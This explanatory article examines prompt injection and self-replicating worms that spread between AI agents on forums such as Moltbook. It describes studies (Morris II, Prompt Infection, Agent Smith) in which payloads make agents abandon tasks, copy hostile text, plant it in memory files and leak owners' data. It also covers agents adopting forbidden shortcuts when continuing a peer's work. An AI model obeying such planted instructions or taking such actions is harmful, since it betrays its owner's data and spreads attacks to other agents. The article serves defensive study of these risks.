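# AI agents reading other AI agents: security risks on shared forums and message boards

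## How text written by one agent becomes another agent's action

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools, keep files and take several steps without a human approving each one. Agents now read a lot of text written by other agents on public forums such as Moltbook (a Reddit-style site meant for posts by agents), in shared documents and chat channels at work, and on messageboards that agents have improvised. An agent acts on what it reads, so anyone who can put text in front of it gains some influence over what it does. That influence can also reach anyone who reads what the agent then writes.

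Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenClaw is a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, loads its files and controls when it runs. Its public documentation is detailed enough to trace one ordinary cycle from start to finish, such as that of an agent whose owner has asked it to keep up with a forum.

### One cycle of an agent that reads a forum

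A timer wakes an OpenClaw agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, according to *Heartbeat*, a page of the project's documentation. The harness then sends the model a standing instruction to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. Nobody needs to start the run, and by default the harness sends no report of it to any outside channel, so the owner can miss a bad run. Someone who manages to change the checklist has a new chance to direct the agent each time it wakes.

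Before the model starts writing, the harness assembles its context, which is all the text the model can see at that moment, from every source. Much of this text comes from persistent files, which an agent keeps between sessions. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists eight that the harness can insert automatically, most of them on every turn. MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, and SOUL.md describes the agent's personality. SOUL.md is an identity file, meaning a persistent file that the harness loads at every start into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that opens the context. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the agent does not choose to read SOUL.md, because the text is already there when the model starts. If an outsider has altered one of these files, the outsider's words reach the model with the same authority as the owner's.

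The agent now calls a web tool, and the harness adds the forum posts to the same context. A scheduled run uses the agent's main session unless the owner changes the setting, so the context also contains her earlier conversations. Any post may contain an instruction aimed at the agents that read it. Avoiding disreputable parts of the forum would not help much, because *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports such instructions on Moltbook in routine discussions about tools and automation.

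After reading the posts, the model may call another tool to open a file, run a command or send an email. The tool runs with the permissions the owner gave the agent, no matter whose words prompted the call. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that sandboxing, which confines commands to an isolated environment, is off unless the owner turns it on. The system prompt includes a short safety reminder, but OpenClaw describes it as advisory and tells owners to enforce limits with tool permissions and approval rules.

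Then the agent writes a reply on the forum. The reply can leak private material from the agent's context. It can also repeat a hostile instruction, word for word or in paraphrase. Other agents will fetch the reply when their own timers fire, and they will see a post by a fellow agent with nothing to show where the instruction came from.

Last, the agent saves a note to itself, such as a line in MEMORY.md about what it learned. This may be the most consequential step of the cycle, though it looks the most harmless, because text from a stranger's post becomes one of the agent's own memories. The next time the agent runs, the harness puts that memory into the context before the agent reads anything else.

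### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Older software solved a similar problem. A website that queries a database can send its commands separately from a visitor's input, so that the database engine never executes the input as a command. Websites that don't do this are exposed to an attack called SQL injection. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model offers no such separation. The model receives the owner's request and the forum post in one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token.

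Developers try to restore a boundary between trusted and untrusted text by training models to give more weight to the system prompt and by having harnesses label outside text as untrusted. OpenClaw, for example, wraps fetched content in markers. But the markers are also text in the sequence, and models follow them only through a learned tendency, which can fail when the phrasing is unfamiliar. OpenClaw also deletes certain strings from fetched pages because some self-hosted models would otherwise process them as the start of a real system message, so a web page could forge one.

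A rule against following any instructions in fetched text would not work either. An owner who asks her agent to install a program from its manual wants it to follow instructions that a stranger wrote. The security researcher Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these models are useful because they follow instructions in content, but they will do so no matter who wrote the instructions.

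Willison coined the term prompt injection for this weakness, by analogy with SQL injection. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. It is direct when the attacker himself addresses the model, and indirect when the text arrives inside content the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker would find embarrassing. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. Indirect injection is nearly always the main concern when agents read each other's posts.

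*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan, the company behind the contest, has since repeated it with newer models, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so these figures describe the first edition and not the current state of the art.

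These rates can overstate or understate the risk. Contestants could see the agent's conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers seldom can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack achieves. But the rates also average over every attempt, including clumsy ones, and a text that has already worked once may do far better than the average. Some attack strategies from the contest worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which matters on a forum because many different models read the same post. OpenClaw recommends the more resistant models to its users, but it also cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once a human attacker adapts to them.

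David C doubts that anyone will ever close the gap completely. He compares a language model to a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable, so designers should limit what it can do after it has been fooled. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an agent's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading strangers' posts would then have almost no privileges. The rule is attractive, but it would also prevent much of what people install OpenClaw to do.

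### The lethal trifecta, and what persistent files add

The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. Willison's lethal trifecta combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, look up its owner's secrets and send them to the attacker. Even a request to load an image from an address the attacker controls can carry the data out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this particular theft. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found the flaw, which vendors mostly fixed by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. Owners who assemble their own set of tools have no vendor to do that for them. Nolan (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that Willison saw all three capabilities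 in the agents people were connecting to Moltbook.

The trifecta is a test for data theft and is less useful for judging how attacks spread. An agent can relay a hostile instruction if it reads untrusted text and writes where other agents will read, even if it has no access to secrets. An owner who keeps her passwords away from her agent has protected herself, but her agent can still pass hostile instructions to others.

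When an agent keeps persistent files, an attacker no longer needs it to act at the moment of reading. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes adding persistent memory to Willison's three capabilities as a fourth. An attacker can plant fragments that each look innocent, wait for the agent to store them, and let a later task combine them. Palo Alto Networks also criticizes OpenClaw for storing web pages, user commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each. The company sells security products, and it argues from OpenClaw's design without running an experiment. Still, its account of the design matches OpenClaw's own pages. HEARTBEAT.md is a plain file that the agent can rewrite on request, and the contents of MEMORY.md are fed back to the agent turn after turn. Starting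 a fresh session normally clears away a bad conversation, but it leaves these files in place.

### Three different risks

In some of the cases since 2024, hostile instructions spread from agent to agent. The attacker writes a payload, which is the text he wants other agents to adopt or act on. Each transfer of the payload between agents is a hop. An infected agent is one that has adopted the payload and will pass it on, although every study has its own test for this. A payload that copies itself from agent to agent without further effort by the attacker is a worm. A payload can also spread by persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas and goals that spread because agents persuaded by them recommend them to others in ordinary messages. In its experiments with teams of coding agents, an agent counts as infected only if its memory file clearly advocates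 the idea.

A feedback loop between agents can form without an attacker. Suppose one agent posts a guess, and another agrees and elaborates. When the first agent next wakes, it reads this agreement as independent support. After a few rounds, both agents have notes that treat the guess as settled. A filter for malicious text won't catch this, because none of the text is malicious. Harmful conduct can also begin without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes "accidental mutation", in which one of many agents doing legitimate work happens upon a forbidden shortcut, and others that read about it may adopt it.

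Misplaced trust in a peer can also do damage, even when the text contains no command and is never passed on. An agent may believe a peer's report that a check has passed, or take over a peer's half-finished job. Wu and colleagues tested the second case with 20 scenarios and four model set-ups. The agents took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of cases when given normal tasks, and in 40 to 95% when told to continue a job that was already heading towards one. Asking them directly for the same harmful result worked 5 to 45 percentage points less often than asking them to continue the job. So an agent may decline a request and yet carry it out when it looks like work in progress.

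These effects are large, but they do not transfer directly to a forum. The experimenters modified a model to misbehave, had it write the unfinished jobs, and presented these to the agents as their own earlier steps, which agents presumably trust more than a stranger's post. Wu and colleagues also did not observe any agent passing the behaviour on to a third. The finding is closer to the situation inside one organisation's system, where agents routinely take over each other's work. Harness defaults can build in the same trust. In OpenClaw, agents on one installation can message each other freely until the owner restricts it.

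### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a payload dies out or takes off depends on two quantities. Let *k* be the number of new agents that each infected agent meets, in the sense that they read something it wrote, and let *p* be the probability that each of them becomes infected. One infected agent then infects on average

R = *k* × *p*

others. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. If R is above 1, each hop tends to produce more new infections than the one before, and this is the case exactly when *k* exceeds 1/*p*.

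Suppose, for illustration, that one reader in five succumbs, so *p* is 0.2 and the threshold, 1/*p*, is 5 new readers per infected agent. If each infected agent reaches 4 new readers, R is 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. If each reaches 10 new readers, R is 2 and the number of newly infected agents doubles at every hop.

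| Hop | New infections, *k* = 4 (R = 0.8) | New infections, *k* = 10 (R = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 32 |

By the fifth hop the second outbreak has reached 63 agents, and the payload is no more convincing than in the first. Only the size of the audience differs. For this reason a low *p* is less reassuring on a forum than in private messages. Suppose, purely for scale, that *p* equalled the lowest success rate in the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5%. A payload would then need more than 200 new readers per infected agent, which is out of the question for one-to-one messages but not for a popular post. (The contest did not measure *p*. It counted harmful actions, and an infected agent must also pass the payload on.)

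The table shows averages, but individual outbreaks vary widely. *Stochastic epidemics in a heterogeneous community* (2020), a mathematical text, shows that an outbreak almost surely stays small when R is at or below 1, while a major outbreak is possible but not certain when R is above 1. In the invented example with R = 2, the payload still has about a 16% chance of dying out, mostly because the first infected agent may convince none of its ten readers.

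The value of *k* depends on how long an agent stays infected. An agent that stays infected for many wakes reaches more readers than one whose owner cleans it up the same day. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-propagating attacks on agents, includes this effect in a projection. With five contacts per cycle and a 5% chance per cycle that someone cleans an infected agent, it projects a reproduction number between 21 and 32. With a 50% chance of clean-up, the same formula gives about 2. These figures come from a model that uses laboratory success rates, and nobody has observed such an outbreak. They still show why a payload saved in a persistent file is much more dangerous than one that disappears when the session ends.

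The simple formula assumes that all agents are equally susceptible, that every contact is with an agent the payload has not yet reached, and that *p* stays the same from hop to hop. *EVOMAL* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to coding agents, describes its version of these assumptions as an approximation for the early phase. None of them holds for long. The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models in the contest shows that agents are not equally susceptible. Once an outbreak has covered much of a population, many contacts are with agents the payload has already reached, so the formula counts infections that cannot happen.

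*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides measurements to compare with the formula, taken from simulations of personal assistants that never talk to each other and only read files their owners exchange. The main test for infection was whether an assistant's memory had kept the attacker's goal. In groups of 30, assistants infected early each passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and this number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Transmission was very uneven, as 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. The biggest spreaders were those whose files had the most readers. The formula's constant *p* was a poor fit when assistants had to carry the payload in memory alone, because they tended to summarise it, reword it or drop parts of it, which weakened it with every hop. The attackers in the main experiments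 got around this by having infected assistants send each new file through an outside service that restored the original wording.

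## The first self-replicating prompts, 2024 to 2025

In early 2024, two research groups showed that an attacker could get a language model to pass a hostile input to the next model, which would pass it on in turn, with no further work by the attacker. Other groups then tried the idea on teams of cooperating agents and began testing defences. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, so the success rates are out of date. The mechanisms are less dated, because agents still keep memories and read each other's output.

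### Copying through an email assistant's memory

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm for AI email assistants and named it Morris II, after the Morris Worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It exploits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software adds the most relevant stored documents to the model's context. An email assistant with RAG keeps the user's mail in a database and, when drafting a reply, retrieves the emails most similar to the one it is answering.

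Suppose an attacker emails Ann, and her assistant stores the email. Later, Ben writes to Ann about something similar, and her assistant retrieves the attacker's email when drafting a reply. The email contains instructions to copy the hostile text into the reply and add private details from the other retrieved emails. If the model follows them, Ben receives the hostile text and Ann's private details, and his own assistant stores both and can spread the text further. Cohen and colleagues call this a "zero-click" attack because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically.

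The first tests used ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini Pro on 50 real emails from one author's account. A copy counted only if it was word for word, while the theft counted if even one private item leaked. The results for Gemini Pro show two effects pulling against each other:

| Emails the assistant retrieves | Chance that the hostile email is among them | Copying and theft succeed once it is | Worm reaches a new mailbox |
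|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about once in 10 emails |

An assistant that retrieves only a few emails will usually miss the hostile one. Retrieving many emails usually includes it, but the model then often fails to carry out the hostile email's instructions.

In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues switched to Gemini 1.5 Flash and to 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed American energy company. The assistant retrieved 20 emails whenever it wrote a reply or expanded a draft. About 20% of the time, it retrieved the worm, which then copied itself and leaked data. As in the earlier example with *p* = 0.2, an outbreak would grow once the owner of each infected mailbox had written to more than five new people, provided they all used such assistants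 and nobody checked the drafts.

That 20% is high largely because the mailboxes were small. An email picked at random from 101 would also be among the 20 retrieved about a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, the chance would be 0.2%, and the threshold would rise from 5 new recipients to at least 500. An attacker can improve the odds by writing about the victim's usual subjects. In a test where the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, a hostile email that opened with a paragraph about Enron came up in 77% of searches, barely better than chance, while one that opened with greetings came up in about 20%.

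Models copied the email reliably once the assistant had retrieved it. Cohen and colleagues passed the worm along chains of 20 mailboxes and guaranteed retrieval at every step. Copying and theft succeeded more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails were in the context. In a comparison of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. The instruction to copy the text exactly protected the payload from the rewording that weakened the one in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

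The stolen data never reaches the attacker, because the worm controls what the assistant writes but not whom it writes to. Cohen and colleagues therefore say the theft is meant to embarrass users in front of the people they correspond with.

The original paper also used Morris II to spread spam, this time with LLaVA, an open model that reads images. The assistant used LLaVA to label each email as spam, as needing a reply or as worth forwarding, and then acted on the label. LLaVA correctly labelled a Cyber Monday advertisement as spam. The researchers then altered the advertisement's picture, almost invisibly, until LLaVA labelled the email for forwarding. This required a copy of the model and knowledge of the assistant's code. The researchers assumed that an email labelled for forwarding would spread, and measured only which contacts LLaVA selected. The paper therefore gives a propagation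 rate for data theft but not for spam.

Google received the findings before publication and classified them in January 2024 as intended behaviour, although its AI red team later asked to meet the researchers. The researchers experimented only on assistants they had written themselves, because they did not want to release a worm. They predicted that such worms would appear in real products within a few years.

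### Instructions passed down a chain of agents

Morris II spreads between different people's assistants. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) asked whether a payload could also take over a team of agents working for one user. In their main set-up, only the first agent reads an outside document. A strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer then work on its output in turn.

The payload instructs each agent to drop its assigned task, do a job suited to its tools, and pass on the whole text. It also carries a shared note where agents add what they find. In the data theft version, one agent reads the poisoned document, another adds records from the user's database to the note, and a third writes code that sends the note to the attacker. A team can therefore complete Willison's lethal trifecta even if no single agent has all three capabilities, and an owner who checks the agents one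 at a time would miss this.

Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 user requests, with hostile text planted in synthetic emails, PDFs and web pages. For scams, malware links and manipulated content, an attack counted as successful if the last agent gave the user the malicious output without revealing the payload. They compared self-replicating prompts with a simpler payload that told the first agent to relay an order to the second but did not copy itself. When all agents could see the full message history, the self-replicating prompts succeeded about 14% more often with GPT-4o and roughly three times as often with GPT-3.5.

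For data theft, however, the simpler payload did about 8% better in longer chains, probably because the self-copying payload required each agent to reproduce a long text as well as do its part of the theft. This advantage depended on agents seeing the full shared history. When they saw only part of it, the simpler payload struggled to get past the second agent. The self-copying payload's success rate fell by only about 20%, even though a single agent that failed to pass it on would end the attack.

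Lee and Tiwari first report that GPT-3.5 resisted better than GPT-4o, but then contradict this by concluding that GPT-4o has the stronger resistance. Their breakdown of failed attacks may explain the contradiction. When the self-copying payload failed, GPT-4o had ignored the hostile text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5, which more often tried to follow the text and failed. This suggests that some of GPT-3.5's apparent safety was incompetence, which would disappear as models improved. Lee and Tiwari themselves conclude that a more capable model does more damage once an attacker has taken it over.

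### Growth in a large population

A payload passed along a chain stops at the last agent, but it can keep spreading in a population where any agent may talk to any other. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated up to one million agents running LLaVA-1.5, each with a short record of recent chats and an album of recent images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and sent it to the other with a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image.

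The attacker's image looked ordinary, but the researchers had optimised its pixels so that the questioner's software would choose it over the rest of the album, the questioner would then ask a harmful question, and the partner would give a harmful answer. An agent counted as infected if it carried the image and produced the exact harmful sentence the researchers had chosen.

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a short equation. Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image, *β* the chance that a carrier who asks the question passes it to a clean partner, and *γ* the chance per round that a carrier loses it. Then

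d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*.

The first term represents new carriers. It contains the factor (1 − *c*) because only clean partners can catch the image, and it is halved because only half the agents ask questions in any round. The second term represents carriers that recover. When carriers are rare, 1 − *c* is close to 1, so their share grows only if *β* is greater than 2*γ*. This is equivalent to R > 1, because an early carrier infects about *β*/2 agents per round and stays infected for about 1/*γ* rounds, which gives R = *β*/(2*γ*).

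In the million-agent run, the image infected almost all agents within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's headline claim is that the infection began with a single agent, but according to its description of the experiment, the researchers planted the image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation. By their equation, starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions. The basic result still holds, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. In runs of 256 agents that did start from one, the image also reached nearly all of them, usually within 24 rounds.

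The speed depends on assumptions that favour the attacker. Every agent talks to a random partner in every round, the questioner always sends an image, and the partner always saves it. The attacker also needs access to the models to optimise the image. The agents need not all run the same model, since an image optimised for two models infected almost all of a population split evenly between them. Written instructions that had not been optimised infected no agents, whether they were sent as text or inside a picture.

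Agents' memory size also affected the spread. Albums discard their oldest image when full, so a smaller album clears the infection sooner. In one setting, cutting the album from ten images to two delayed the point at which 90% of agents were misbehaving at once from about round 18 to round 23. In some failed attacks with fainter alterations, the image kept spreading but its carriers stopped producing the exact harmful sentence, so monitoring only for bad behaviour would have undercounted them.

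Lee and Tiwari found a similar dependence on memory when they placed text payloads in a simulated town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, which also chatted in random pairs. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. Without an instruction to the rating model, GPT-4o rated the payload 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. With the instruction, the payload received a 10 and reached every agent in about 5 turns in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest.

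### Defences and their cost in cooperation

According to the threshold in *Agent Smith*, defenders can stop an outbreak without blocking every attack if they make infection rare enough, or recovery fast enough, that *β* is no more than 2*γ*. Gu and colleagues leave open how to build a practical defence that achieves this.

Because the worm must copy itself to spread, the revised Morris II paper presents a filter that compares each draft with the emails that went into the context and warns the user when the overlap is suspicious. On Enron mail, the filter caught all the worms and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of drafts. It was less accurate on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails, and Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who were trying to evade it. An attacker could try asking for a paraphrase instead of an exact copy. A filter for copied text would also do little against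 an idea that agents persuade each other to pass on in their own words.

Lee and Tiwari tried putting the sending agent's name in front of each message to show the next agent that it had not come from the user. On its own, this tagging cut the attack success rate by only 5%. An agent may still follow instructions in a message labelled as coming from another agent.

Tagging worked much better when combined with other defenses. One was marking, in which the software inserts a special symbol to separate the user's words from those of other agents. Marking alone stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted their payload to it, after which 76% got through. Marking and tagging together stopped every attack, though this result should be read with some caution because marking alone had also done so at first. Tagging let 3% through when combined with a rule never to modify the user's instructions,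 and 16% when combined with repeating the user's instructions around each agent's message. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get past tagging.

Later work on injection within a single system relies more on the system's design for defence. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a six-agent system and reported that four architectural defences together cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

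In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemical facility run by cooperating agents. An attacker controlled one agent and used it to corrupt the others, and malicious instructions spread over several hops. The researchers tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two versions of what they called vaccination, which gave agents false memories of having safely handled a malicious request. These defences reduced both the spread of malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out, but they tended to reduce the agents' ability to work together.

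This trade-off is hard to avoid when a defence works by making agents more suspicious. A request to change a procedure without the usual explanation could come from an attacker or from a colleague in a hurry. If the agent can't tell which, greater caution will lead it to refuse both. Tests of a defence therefore need to measure whether agents still act on legitimate requests as well as how often they are infected, because a team that ignored all its messages would have an infection rate of zero.

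### What the simulations left untested

In each of these experiments, one group of researchers controlled all the agents. The Enron mailboxes represented different people, but they all used the same assistant, model and settings. The agents in *Prompt Infection* and in the chemical facility belonged to one organisation and had good reason to follow each other's instructions. Agents on a public forum have different owners, who choose different models, permissions and safety rules. These agents have much less reason to follow each other's instructions, but there is also no common operator who could install a filter for all of them.

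Most of the tools were stand-ins too. Cohen and colleagues avoided live email products. In *Agent Smith*, the function that agents could call to "purge" humans only printed a line of text. A real tool might reject the call, require the owner's approval or fail for a technical reason, but it might also do far more harm. Researchers began to address this gap in 2026 by testing ClawWorm and other worms on working agents.

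The biggest difference from a forum is probably that the agents in these studies had little choice about what to read. The software in *Agent Smith* delivered the image and saved it, and the chain in *Prompt Infection* gave each agent the previous agent's output to work on. Even in Morris II, a search algorithm chose which emails the model would see. A forum agent can skip a post, read it without replying, or reply without repeating any of it, and each of these choices lowers *p*. The studies of 2024 and 2025 measured what happens after a hostile message reaches an agent that is expected to respond, so they don't show how often agents would pick up such a message on their own.

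## Moltbook: how the forum worked and who was writing on it

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where AI agents with different owners could choose what to read and whether to answer. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment, and vote posts up or down, while humans are only meant to watch. Schlicht says AI wrote all the code. According to *Moltbook*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax that draws on NBC News, he left much of the daily work to his own OpenClaw agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which welcomed newcomers and deleted spam. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, and people around the world were sharing screenshots of agents that discussed their own consciousness or preached a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism.

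### How an agent joins and takes part

An owner sends her agent to Moltbook by telling it to read skill.md, an instruction file on the site. The agent follows the file and registers through Moltbook's API, which lets software send commands directly to the site. It receives an access token, which works like a password, and a link the owner can use to claim the account. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, explains that she claims it by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. To post on Moltbook, the agent sends a title, a text and the name of a community. The text comes from the owner's computer or server, so Moltbook receives only the finished message. A person who has the token can send a message in the same way.

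The skill file also includes an instruction for the agent to add an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist that OpenClaw reads at every wake. If enough time has passed since the last visit, the agent should fetch another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow it. The interval was four hours at first, and Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes the early routine, in which the agent checked the feed, possibly commented or posted, and moved on, with no step for checking replies to its own posts.

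This gives the site a lot of power over its members. An agent with the skill installed follows a text that Moltbook can rewrite at any time, and nothing changes in the owner's own files when it does. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity in the week before and after each change (four days after, for the last one). Four of the changes were:

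| Change to Moltbook's instructions | What followed |
|---|---|
| 5 February: check in every 30 minutes | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February: limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
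| About 1 March: do not post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard limits and explicit checklist steps but ignore general advice. The figures only partly support this. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but their share of the community only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts there also fell, by about 79%. The end of a burst of bulk posting on 11 and 12 February probably explains most of the drop. The March revision also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but agents didn't take part in more of their own threads over the next four days. The defaults in the files did clearly affect where agents posted. Every example of how to post used the "general" community, and 63% of all posts ended up there.

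### The open database

On 31 January researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the flaw to a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such keys are harmless if the database has rules about which records a visitor may see, but Moltbook had not set any. The database held access tokens for about 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys. It also listed about 17,000 human owners. Wiz contacted Schlicht that evening, and he fixed the last vulnerability a little over three hours later. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently.

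Wiz could also write to the database. Moltbook's first fixes blocked access to the tokens and private messages, but Wiz could still edit posts, which it showed by replacing the title and text of a live post.

An agent reading Moltbook sees a name, a score and some text, but during the exposure it could not rely on any of them. Someone with an agent's token could publish new posts in its name. An attacker with write access could also replace a popular post's text with instructions while keeping its author and votes, so that agents arriving later would read the attacker's words under a name they had reason to trust. The supposed author would not find out unless it reread the post, and even then it might mistake the forged words for its own. Restoring the post would not help agents that had already saved a note about the forged version. Without a cryptographic signature on each post, a reader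 cannot detect such a change.

Wiz reports no misuse by anyone else, but says the flaw raises questions about every post, vote and reputation score from the period of exposure. It does not say when that period began. The posts that made Moltbook famous date from the three days before Wiz found the flaw.

### Who wrote the posts?

Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely humans operating fleets of bots, because it had 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. But that average is a poor guide to the typical owner, since Moltbook did not limit registrations. Gal Nagli of Wiz said on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report. If Moltbook's total included these test accounts, they made up a third of it.

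Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost the opposite among agents with a linked X account. All but eight of the 106,916 X accounts in their data had exactly one agent. The two counts are compatible because registering takes one automatic request, while linking an owner takes some effort, and most registered accounts have never had a verified owner. However, they go too far when they infer that there were no bot farms. One person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the X accounts in the data had neither a profile picture nor a biography.

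The number of owners doesn't show who wrote the posts. An owner may type a post herself, give her agent a topic, or write a personality into SOUL.md and leave the agent alone for weeks. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* relays a CNBC report that each post appeared to result from explicit human direction, but that can't be true of every account, because the busiest one in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. The evidence is firmer for some of the famous screenshots. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced several of them to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

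In *The Moltbook Illusion*, which reports Stewart's work, Li (2026) tried to estimate the human share from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so Li expected agents left to themselves to post at regular intervals and human interventions to break the rhythm. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours score 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but score 1.44. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts by 10 February, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between. The other 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

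*Autoreflection* (2026) objects that irregular timing does not prove human involvement. An agent may wake early because another account mentioned it, or stop because its owner closed her laptop. It may also wake and decide not to post. If an agent posts at each scheduled wake with probability *q*, independently of its earlier choices, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *q*). It must post on more than three wakes out of four to score below 0.5, and an agent that posts on one wake in ten scores 0.95 with no human involved. The change of schedule on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data, could make even a perfectly regular agent score as irregular. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half hour for two days would score 1.24.

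An account can have irregular timing and still be run by software. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running in March had irregular timing, although their typical gap between actions was under four minutes. For one of them it was 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any human types. These figures include comments, which Li left out. Regular timing shows that software sent the posts, but a person may have written the text.

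Li's main check on the method relied on an unplanned outage, when Moltbook went offline for about two days after the database exposure and reset every token. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that human-run accounts came back first. But every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, so an early return mainly shows that the owner was attentive. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports the opposite order, with heartbeat-driven agents resuming posting before human operators, and counts this as support for the method too.

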